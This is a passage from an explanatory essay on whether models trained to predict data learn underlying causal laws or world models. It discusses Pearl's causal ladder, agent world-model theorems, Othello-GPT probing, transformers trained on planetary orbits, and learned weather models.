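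Chen and colleagues should answer the same question about their Comment. They say that false statements do not disqualify a model, because people also have false memories, and that slow learning does not either, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one year. They also do not count the lack of a body or of independent goals against a model. Each exemption has some merit, but together they leave few failures that could show that a model lacks general intelligence. One such failure might be that models still lack an ability nearly all adults have after developers have made a serious effort to train it.

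## What theory says a good predictor must have learned

Several accounts of a system can fit the same behaviour. We can rule some of them out mathematically, because for certain kinds of success we can work out what any system must have learned, however it works inside.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known argument of this kind in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). Patel had suggested that a system trained to imitate people could at best match them. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led ...". People write what they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor would have to infer them. He thought it could then also predict what a person far wiser than the rest of us would write, even though no such person exists.

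### Prediction as compression

We can make "predicting well" exact. Let p(x) be the true probability that token x comes next after a given text, and q(x) the probability the model gives it. The model's expected error is the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy, the unpredictability in the text that no predictor can remove. D is the penalty for wrong probabilities, which is never negative and is zero only if q equals p for every token. If the ice cube sentence ends in "gone" 70% of the time and "tiny" 30% of the time, the entropy is 0.88 bits. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an expected error of 1 bit, so its penalty is 0.12 bits.

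The error is measured in bits because it is also the length of a code. To compress a text, an encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the actual token's segment, divides that segment in the same way for the next token, and so on. The final segment's width is the product of the actual tokens' probabilities, and a binary number that identifies the segment needs about as many bits as the sum of the errors. A model with a lower loss (average error) therefore produces shorter files. Anyone with the same model can reverse the steps to recover the text.

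If the recipient doesn't have the model, we have to send it too. A table of the whole training text would predict the text perfectly but would be just as long, so sending it wouldn't shorten the message. The message gets shorter when the model uses regularities that apply to many passages. This is the best reason to expect a good predictor to pick up something about the world, since facts about heat and ice, for example, help predict many sentences.

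But a regularity need not be a cause. The Babylonian scheme compressed centuries of eclipse dates into a few numbers without any geometry. Mathematically, a perfect predictor must respond to every difference in the preceding text that changes the probabilities of what follows, but it can ignore any fact that never affects the text. For example, if stories about hot tea continue differently from stories about freezers, it has to distinguish between them.

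Real models are imperfect predictors, and a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in knowledge. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some piece of physics, and a model that lacks it gives the right token a probability of 0.25. Learning the physics would reduce the loss by at most 2 bits on each of those tokens, or 0.0002 bits per token on average. Even if a scaling law correctly forecasts a model's average loss, we can't infer from it which pieces of knowledge the model will have.

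The guarantee also covers only texts that occur. A request for the words of someone wiser than anyone alive may have no counterpart in the training data, and two models with the same loss could answer it very differently. Sutskever's argument that predicting people could lead to surpassing them therefore depends on how models generalise. He has since become less optimistic about that, and the Yale Review quotes him as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

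### The same observations from different causes

A standard example shows why even perfect prediction may not reveal what causes what. Let X be 1 when a pump is running and Y be 1 when a lamp is on. Each is 1 half the time, and they agree 90% of the time. Both are on in 45% of observations, both are off in 45%, only the pump is on in 5%, and only the lamp is on in 5%.

The pump might power the lamp through a slightly unreliable circuit, the lamp might control the pump through a light sensor, or a hidden timer might switch the pump and, less reliably, the lamp. All three arrangements can produce exactly these percentages, but they differ in what happens if somebody forces the pump on.

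| Arrangement | Chance the lamp is on when we see the pump running | Chance the lamp is on when we force the pump on |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A hidden timer causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The best possible predictor needs 1 bit for the first variable and 0.47 bits for the second, whichever arrangement is real. A million more observations would not show which one it is. Preferring shorter programs doesn't distinguish the first two arrangements either, because swapping the names X and Y turns one program into the other.

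### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. At the first level, seeing, we ask how likely the lamp is to be on given that the pump is running, which Pearl writes as P(Y | X = 1). At the second, doing, we ask how likely the lamp is to be on if we switch the pump on ourselves, written P(Y | do(X = 1)). At the third, imagining, we know the pump and lamp are both on and ask whether the lamp would have been on if the pump had been off.

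Just as observation alone can't always tell us what an intervention would do, experiments can't always tell us what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose we know that the pump affects the lamp. One possible circuit copies the pump's state to the lamp but randomly reverses it 10% of the time. Another copies it 80% of the time and otherwise sets the lamp by a coin toss. With either circuit, the lamp matches the pump 90% of the time in any experiment we run on the pump. But suppose the pump and lamp are both on now. The first circuit can't have reversed the pump's state, so the lamp would have been off if the pump had been off. With the second circuit, there is a one in nine chance that the coin toss lit the lamp and it would have been on anyway.

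In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie placed machine learning on the first level. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), Mackenzie asked Pearl whether that had changed. Pearl said it had, because the data are now text, which can contain information about the other two levels. He had asked ChatGPT about a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot on a captain's signal. With some prompting, it correctly answered that the prisoner would have died even if one soldier had held his fire.

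Text makes such a difference because it can include the results of experiments. Suppose the training data include a report that engineers switched the pump on by hand 100 times and the lamp came on 90 times. Under the other two arrangements, the lamp would have come on about 50 times, so the arrangements no longer produce the same data. A predictor of reports has to reflect this difference, even though it has never operated a pump. It can be misled if the reports are wrong, and it has to generalise to experiments that nobody has described.

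Pearl still held that ChatGPT "doesn't have a causal model itself". He expected that it would need to be prompted again from scratch to answer a question about inoculations with the same causal structure as the firing squad example. This prediction about transfer concerned a 2023 model, and we can't determine from the ladder of causation alone whether it holds for later ones.

Besides records of other people's experiments, a learner can get causal knowledge from descriptions of causes and from its own actions, according to a commenter in *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Pearl rated reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, at "level one and three-fourths". He said a program can learn from many games that one chess move wins more often than another, but can infer nothing about a third move it has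 not tried. This is true of a program that keeps a separate score for each move. A neural network can score an untried move by its resemblance to others, though that score may be wrong.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a learner could pick up how to experiment from records alone. They generated systems of five variables with varying causal links. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to maximise a chosen one. The learner trained only by imitating recordings of the expert. In every training system, variable D had no influence on variable E. In the test systems, the strongest influence on E ran through D. The learner experimented, found the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's much more closely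 than those of rules based on correlation.

This weakens a common objection to learning from text. The Yale Review quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning as writing in 2022 that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Mitchell explains this there partly by saying that people constantly intervene in the world while language models passively predict. Lampinen and colleagues' learner was passive throughout its training and still acquired a strategy for finding causes, though at test time it had to intervene rather than only observe. A chatbot without tools can't intervene in the physical world, but an agent that can run programs or control equipment can.

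### When the order of events reveals causes

In the pump example, we observe X and Y at the same moment. We can learn more from prediction if we have a record over time. If knowing the pump's state a minute ago improves a forecast of the lamp that already uses the lamp's own past, that suggests the pump influences the lamp.

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) prove a version of this in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*. Under their assumptions, a small change in a past value alters a perfect predictor's probabilities for a later variable if and only if the earlier variable directly causes the later one. The whole diagram of delayed causes can therefore be worked out from a perfect predictor. In simulations, transformers (the type of network behind language models) recovered these diagrams about as well as specialised methods, or better.

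The assumptions exclude the hardest cases. Causes must take at least one time step to act, and the predictor's input must go back far enough to include them all. Influences must not cancel exactly. Most importantly, no hidden factor may create a misleading link. A timer that switched on the pump first and the lamp a minute later would break this last condition, because the pump would then help to forecast the lamp without affecting it.

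Despite the paper's title, the theorem isn't specific to transformers. Wang and colleagues note that it holds for any model that fits the probabilities. The theorem also doesn't carry over easily to language models, because text often doesn't present events in the order they happened. A newspaper might report a fire before mentioning the faulty wiring that caused it.

### Agents that pursue long goals

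We can infer more about what a system has learned if it acts successfully. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes researchers' use of "world model" in several senses. In the 2025 proof, the term means an estimate of the probability of every possible next state of the environment, given each current state and action.

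The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities. The agent sees the state completely and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a series of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest series. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent was built or trained.

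The proof can be illustrated with a lever that opens a door with an unknown probability P. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button and then pull the lever 100 times, succeeding if the door opens at most 60 times. Or it can press a blue button first and succeed if the door opens more than 60 times. The agent can't influence the lever, so it should press the button for the more likely outcome. If P is 0.7, it should press blue. We then repeat the test with 65, 70, 75 and so on in place of 60. Dividing the number at which the agent switches from blue to red by 100 gives us an estimate of P without looking inside the agent.

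The agent can choose badly when the two outcomes are almost equally likely, which is why the estimate is approximate. Richens and colleagues show that its error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.14 at depth 11 and 0.045 at depth 101. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have learned more accurate probabilities. The researchers also tested a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average.

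The result does not extend to short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve with their next action. Suppose one lever opens a door 90% of the time and another 60%. An agent that wants the door open immediately only has to know that the first lever is better, and it would make the same choice if the figures were 30% and 20%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices of this kind do not usefully narrow down what the probabilities could be.

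The theorem doesn't cover a language model that has only learned to predict text, because it doesn't pursue goals. We can read the model's next-token probabilities directly, but they describe text, and the lever procedure gives us no way to derive predictions about the world from them. An agent that works for hours on a program comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, though it rarely sees the complete state of its environment.

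Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the proof to agents that see only part of their environment or choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds, because the goals refer to the true states and an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looked the same could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about that world. The result might also fail if the agent had to act quickly, he adds, since the proof lets it wander at random for any length of time.

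For agents that do meet the conditions, the theorem is strong evidence that rules of thumb are not enough. The agents must have learned what their actions do, which is knowledge at Pearl's level of doing. They need not know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, and Richens and colleagues point out that the probabilities almost always fit both directions. The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain this knowledge, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

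Success on only a few goals requires much less knowledge of the world. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) examined three kinds of agent with a built-in component for predicting what happens next, using simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Some agents earned high rewards even though this component's predictions went wrong within a few steps. Across 30 tasks, one agent's rewards had essentially no correlation with the accuracy of its predictions. A high score on one task is therefore poor evidence of an accurate world model, even in a system designed to have one. These results are consistent with the theorem, which requires competence at many goals and allows the knowledge to be anywhere in the agent.

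### A claimed proof that learning cannot get there

If general agents need accurate world models, training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate world model, which Richens and colleagues expect to be extremely hard in the real world. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) goes much further and claims to prove that learning human-like intelligence from data is computationally intractable. That would refute the claim about method. An intractable problem can be solvable in principle, but the work grows too fast for large cases to be solved in practice. For example, a method that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about a million when n is 20 and about 10³⁰ when n is 100.

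They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A suitable program of limited size is guaranteed to exist. She only needs a reasonable chance of finding a program that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random choice would. The size of the problem, n, is the length of a situation's description.

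The proof relies on a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. Given pairs of inputs and outputs, we must decide whether a small, efficient program predicts every output or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient method, we could run it on these pairs and check whether the resulting program beat chance on new ones, which would solve Hirahara's problem. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that she cannot have such a method, and that any AI built in the near future is at best a "decoy".

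Guerzhoy found the gap in the proof (*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, 2024). The pairs in Hirahara's problem can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one that uses cryptography to be unpredictable. The proof shows that no efficient method works for all such sources, but Dr Ingenia needs a method that works for only one of them, human behaviour, which is highly structured. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is obviously easy.

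One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. With pen and paper, they write down intermediate steps, which may make the behaviour easier to learn. Some human behaviour can't be learned from examples, such as the messages of someone who encrypts them with a secret key. But other people couldn't predict those messages either, and we don't consider them unintelligent for it.

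Guerzhoy's objection succeeds, so the proof gives no reason to think that learning from human data must fail. He adds that he has not proved the opposite. To prove either, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically, which nobody has done, and take into account the learner's inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to adopt when several fit the data. Averaged over every conceivable problem, no learner beats any other, but networks designed for images learn very well from natural photographs because their bias suits such data. Experiments are needed to find out whether a transformer's bias leads it to the laws behind its data or to a collection of separate local rules, and researchers have run them on transformers trained on the orbits of planets.

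## Experiments with models trained in small artificial worlds

Astronomers could predict the orbits of planets very accurately before anyone could explain them. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse, with the Sun at one of the ellipse's two foci. Someone who knows a planet's ellipse can predict its position years ahead. But the ellipse doesn't explain why the planet stays on it, and it is no help with a falling apple or the tides. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, published in 1687, covers all of these. It gives the force F between two bodies:

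F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. The formula and Newton's laws of motion together imply Kepler's elliptical orbits.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did also learns something like Newton's law. (A foundation model is one that people train once on a large body of data and then adapt to many tasks.)

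### A model trained on orbits

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the bodies either every week or every six months. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion of these tokens, none of which encoded forces.

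The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. R² measures the share of variation in the data that the predictions account for, from 0 for always guessing the average to 1 for perfect predictions. The model could also continue an orbit using its own earlier predictions as input. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that every planet stayed at its last known position.

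To look for Newton's law in the model, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples, to output the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A model that already represents masses and distances should need few examples, because force is a simple function of mass and distance. The researchers first supplied the true force at 1% of the points in the orbits of our solar system. The model's predictions for the remaining points were poor in both size and direction.

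They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. This time they also ran symbolic regression, which searches combinations of simple mathematical operations for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, on five random samples of the model's predictions. This produced five different formulas, all nonsensical, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five do not contain the distance.

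Vafa and colleagues gave the same task to a simple method that knew the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the most similar known cases. The search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times, so the search itself was not at fault.

They conclude that the model extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This slightly overstates the result, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned model, which computes a single function. The five unrelated formulas mainly show that no simple formula fits the model's predictions, which is enough to rule out Newton's law but reveals little about what the model had learned instead.

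### The inductive bias probe

A model might fail to produce the force while still representing the masses, positions and velocities in some other way. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It examines how a model extrapolates from a few examples, because this indicates which situations the model treats as the same.

One of their artificial worlds is simple enough to show how the probe works. A counter stands on the leftmost of a row of squares, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it in place. Take three lists of moves:

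- A is "right", which ends on square 2.
- B is "right, right, left", which also ends on square 2.
- C is "right, right", which ends on square 3.

The test of a model that has learned to predict such lists goes as follows:

1. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on a small set of move lists, each with the label of the square where it ends.
3. Have this copy label other lists, including A, B and C.
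4. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy. The researchers did this 100 times, with 100 examples each time.

The probe measures the pattern of labels across copies, so the labels from any one copy need not be correct. If none of a copy's examples ended on square 3, either label for C is a reasonable guess. The invented results below show the labels for A, B and C, in that order, from four copies of each of three models.

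| | Model that tracks the square | Model that does not respect state | Model that does not distinguish state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Copy 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Copy 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Copy 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B agree | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| A and C agree | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

A model respects state if it always gives A and B the same label, because both end on the same square. It distinguishes state if its labels for A and C agree only half the time, as they would by chance. A model needs both properties, because one that gave every list the same label would respect state perfectly without distinguishing between states. The score for each property runs from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one.

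On a row of five squares, every type of model that Vafa and colleagues pretrained always chose a legal move, never one that went off the end of the row. Yet the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one token at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. A plausible reason is that a transformer can look back over the whole input at every step, while an LSTM has to carry forward a summary, and the best short summary is the number of the square. All the models did well on two squares and worse as the row got longer.

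For orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so the researchers replaced the 0 and 1 labels with random linear functions of these numbers. The model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states. The result was almost the same in an easier version with only two bodies of similar mass, in which the model had to fill in missing values along orbits it had partly seen.

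### Reading an Othello board from inside a model

Earlier experiments with the board game Othello had given more favourable results. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The colour of a disc can therefore depend on many moves after the one that placed it.

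Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of squares the players had chosen, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

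The researchers then used a probe to look for a representation of the board inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from a model's activations, the numbers passing through its internal layers. This one predicted whether a given square was empty, black or white. It was wrong for 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for a probe of an untrained copy of the model.

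A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the model's activations partway through its computation, until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of mismatches was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses its internal board to choose moves.

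Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model stores each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. Using these labels, a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, correctly classified up to 99.6% of squares. A simple probe is better evidence that the model represents the board than a complex one, because a complex probe might compute the board state itself.

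Even a linear probe might succeed just because much of the board is easy to infer from the list of moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore argues that a probe's score means little until we compare it with how well simple features of the input predict the same thing. A crude baseline for Othello is to guess the most common state of each square at that point in the game. According to Nanda and colleagues, this is right only about 62% of the time, far less often than the probe. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

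But these models do not always rely on their internal representation of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer model in which a probe could read the board, but editing the representation did not properly change the moves. The edits worked in a four-layer model. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, so it probably has a shortcut for crowded boards.

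Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, not just whether its top choice is legal. That probability rises during the game, to about 7% near the end. They also describe an earlier finding that a version trained on championship games would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board.

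### Enough of the board to choose a move

Vafa and colleagues also applied their inductive bias probe to Othello. Their transformer's top choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time, but on the probe it scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing between boards. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored higher on both after the same fine-tuning, at 0.71 and 0.84.

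This seems to be because the model treated boards as alike when they allowed the same next moves. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not. The other four types of model showed the same pattern. The researchers also fine-tuned one of these, a Mamba model, to output the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one.

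We should expect this from training on the next move alone, since a model can ignore any difference between boards that doesn't affect that move. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, but a transformer processes the whole game again at every turn, so it can account for the difference once it affects the next move.

Even so, training on games helped a lot with new questions about the board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to say whether there were more black or white discs. The transformer trained on games was right 95.6% of the time, and one without that training 75.4%. On whether black had more discs in the top or the bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. On a question about the edge squares, they were 99.6% and 96.7%.

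Among the five types of pretrained model, those with better probe scores tended to do better on these questions, which supports using the probe to compare them. But pretraining lowered the transformer's probe score while raising its accuracy on all three questions, so the probe would have been misleading about the value of pretraining. One likely explanation is that the probe's labels are random. Very similar boards can have different labels, so the model has to identify each board exactly, whereas counting discs can give the right answer even if a few squares are wrong.

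The Othello results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers use different standards for what counts as a world model. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a working definition of a world model as an internal representation from which the hidden state, here the board, can be reconstructed. Othello-GPT largely meets this definition. Vafa and colleagues require that a model also learn new tasks in terms of the board, and their models fall well short of that standard.

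### Why the orbit model had trouble with distance

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the model's failure on orbits partly to how it received its data. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and before training these lists are random. Neighbouring bins therefore start with unrelated lists, and the model has to learn from examples which of the 7,000 bins lie next to each other.

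The model learned a poor map of space. Liu and colleagues examined the model that the original researchers had released and tried to read each bin's position from its list of numbers. The best linear fit had an R² of only 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit fell into four blurred clumps. The model therefore could not accurately calculate the distances that Newton's law depends on.

To find out when a good map emerges, they trained small transformers on a point that swings back and forth along a line. The shortfall in the quality of the map closely followed a formula:

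1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of bins. Doubling the data divides the shortfall by about 2.2, and halving the number of bins divides it by about 2.5. Using more than eight numbers to represent each token made little difference. Fewer bins also make positions coarser, which limits how far the number of bins can be reduced.

The alternative to tokens was to give the model the coordinates directly. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked less well. When the model continued an orbit from its own predictions, small errors built up, and the simulated planets soon fell into the star or flew off. Liu and colleagues largely solved the problem by adding random noise to the positions during training, so that the model learned to correct small errors. With the right amount of noise, this model predicted better than the models that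 used tokens, whatever the size of the training set.

### Ellipses or forces

After these changes, the model learned Kepler's description of orbits rather than Newton's. When the input was the last 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions and orientation of the planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for force. When Liu and colleagues cut the input to the last two positions, the probes read force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with only about 0.9.

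Newton's laws explain why two positions make such a difference. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is given approximately by

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

With no force, the planet would repeat its last step, as the first two terms describe. A model that receives two positions has only the acceleration left to work out, which is the star's pull on each kilogram of the planet. With 100 positions, the model can instead fit a curve through them and extend it.

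The model that fitted ellipses was better at predicting far ahead because it could average out noise over many positions. The model that computed forces was more sensitive to errors in the two positions it had. The model with the lower prediction error was therefore the one further from Newton's law. For systems like these, a falling error is poor evidence that a model is getting closer to the mechanism behind its data.

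We expect the force model to do better in truly new situations, such as a planet orbiting two stars, whose path is generally not an ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate something similar but did not test it.

Their result shows that a transformer can learn to represent force from positions alone, but the researchers made the task easier. They knew from Newton's laws that two positions were enough, and their artificial world was simpler than the original one. Every star had the same mass, so the pull depended only on distance, whereas stars in the data of Vafa and colleagues ranged from half to five times the mass of the Sun. Two positions show how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly its path bends, so they can't reveal the star's mass. Cutting the original model's input to two positions would therefore not have enabled it to represent force.

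### Does fine-tuning damage what it measures?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it may destroy the knowledge it is meant to detect. They repeated the orbit experiment, but left the pretrained model unchanged and read the force from its activations with a linear probe.

On 50 test sets from outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so much of the 0.91 came from the model's own processing. Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning weakened the model's encoding of speed and of distance from the star but left its encoding of mass intact.

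They attribute the damage to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun. That is a fair criticism of the test on our own solar system. But the five nonsensical formulas came from a test that used stars of many different masses, so this kind of narrowness can't explain them.

Fine-tuning can also make a model seem to have learned more than it had before the test. Internò and colleagues tested models that had not learned to predict a supernova explosion well. Probes of the unchanged models could barely recover the explosion's internal energy, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. After full fine-tuning, the correlation rose to 0.71, because the model had learned the answer during the test.

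The probe on the orbit model did not recover Newton's law either. Its estimates of force were wrong by 24.5% on average. Symbolic regression on those estimates gave a formula with the correct 1/r² term, but it added another term that depended on distance and the star's mass. In Newton's law, the masses only multiply 1/r².

A high correlation can also be weak evidence that a model learned something in training. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) trained models on video of a swinging pendulum and searched their activations for a quantity that stays constant, as the pendulum's energy does. The quantity he found in trained models had a correlation of about 0.97 with energy, but the same search in six untrained models gave correlations of up to 0.91. His search allowed more complicated formulas than a linear probe does, so we can't compare these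 correlations directly with the one for orbits.

Bao has better evidence that the trained models had learned something about energy. When the models predicted future frames on their own, the energy drifted, and pushing it back to its starting value at each step reduced the prediction error by about 3%. The models had encoded a physical constraint, but their predictions violated it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider show how a probe can miss this kind of failure. They built an artificial planner that represented the state of its environment perfectly, but they added noise to its predictions of how that state would change. The planner performed worse, even though probes still read the state without error.

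The two sides are therefore measuring partly different things. Internò and colleagues show that the orbit model contains approximate information about force. Vafa and colleagues show that the model did not build on this information when it learned a new task. Building on information in this way is closer to what we usually mean by understanding. Fine-tuning may not have been a fair test of this, however. Researchers can avoid the problem by putting the examples in a prompt, which leaves the parameters unchanged, but this only works if the model can learn from prompts.

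### From small models to frontier systems

Vafa and colleagues tried this with three large language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test was very small. Each model received five simulated solar systems, with 450 positions of one planet in each. For 10 of these positions, the prompt gave the strength of the force, labelled only as "outcome", and the model had to predict it for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor.

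The masses are constant within each system, so someone who guessed that the outcome falls with the square of the distance could work out the constant from one known value and calculate all the others. The models may have failed to guess this, or guessed it and then failed to write out hundreds of correct numbers. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and newer models might do better. Tests in which frontier models must discover the laws of invented worlds are a better guide to this ability.

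Small models have a great advantage over frontier systems for research because researchers know the true law and everything in the training data. A chatbot that states Newton's law may be repeating a textbook, but the orbit model was trained only on orbits, so it could have produced the law only by inferring it from them.

This makes small models well suited to disproving general claims. Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that training on the next token can produce only surface correlations, and the orbit model is a counterexample to the claim that near-perfect prediction guarantees that a model has learned the underlying law. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also describe their results as counterexamples, not as evidence that every such model fails.

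Counterexamples don't show which outcome is more common in a frontier system. The orbit model calls for particular caution because it was trained on only one kind of motion, and ellipses were enough to predict all of it, so its training did little to favour a more general law. Newton could compare the Moon with objects falling on Earth, and language models train on text about both, as well as on explanations and reports of experiments. If compression favours rules that cover many cases, such varied data should favour general laws more strongly than orbits alone do, but none of these experiments tested that.

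These experiments offer some evidence against the claim that scaling present methods will be enough. With 7,000 bins, Liu and colleagues found that very large amounts of data brought diminishing returns and that a longer list of numbers for each token did not help, while a change in design made a large difference. But the design that led the model to learn forces would be useless for language, because a model that could see only the last two tokens could not follow a sentence. We can conclude that more data and larger models are sometimes an inefficient substitute for a better design, but not that frontier developers are overlooking a similar fix.

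The systems in practical use that are most similar to the orbit model are probably those that forecast the weather or predict protein structures, rather than chatbots. Weather and protein models also learn mainly from records of a single domain, and people want to use them for storms and molecules unlike any in those records.

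## Tests of weather and protein models outside their training data

Traditional weather forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into a grid and use the equations of physics to calculate how the air in each cell moves, warms and carries moisture over a short time step. They repeat this until they reach the forecast date. They use approximate formulas for clouds and other processes smaller than a cell.

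Most learned models contain no such equations. A neural network takes in the state of the whole atmosphere and outputs its state 6 to 24 hours later. For a longer forecast, this output becomes the next input. Developers train the network on about 40 years of past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned models outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that learned models still depend on physics-based models for their training data and starting conditions.

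The equations of motion apply to winds of any strength, including those of a storm stronger than any on record, but a neural network's ability to forecast such a storm depends on what it has learned from weaker ones.

### Training without strong cyclones

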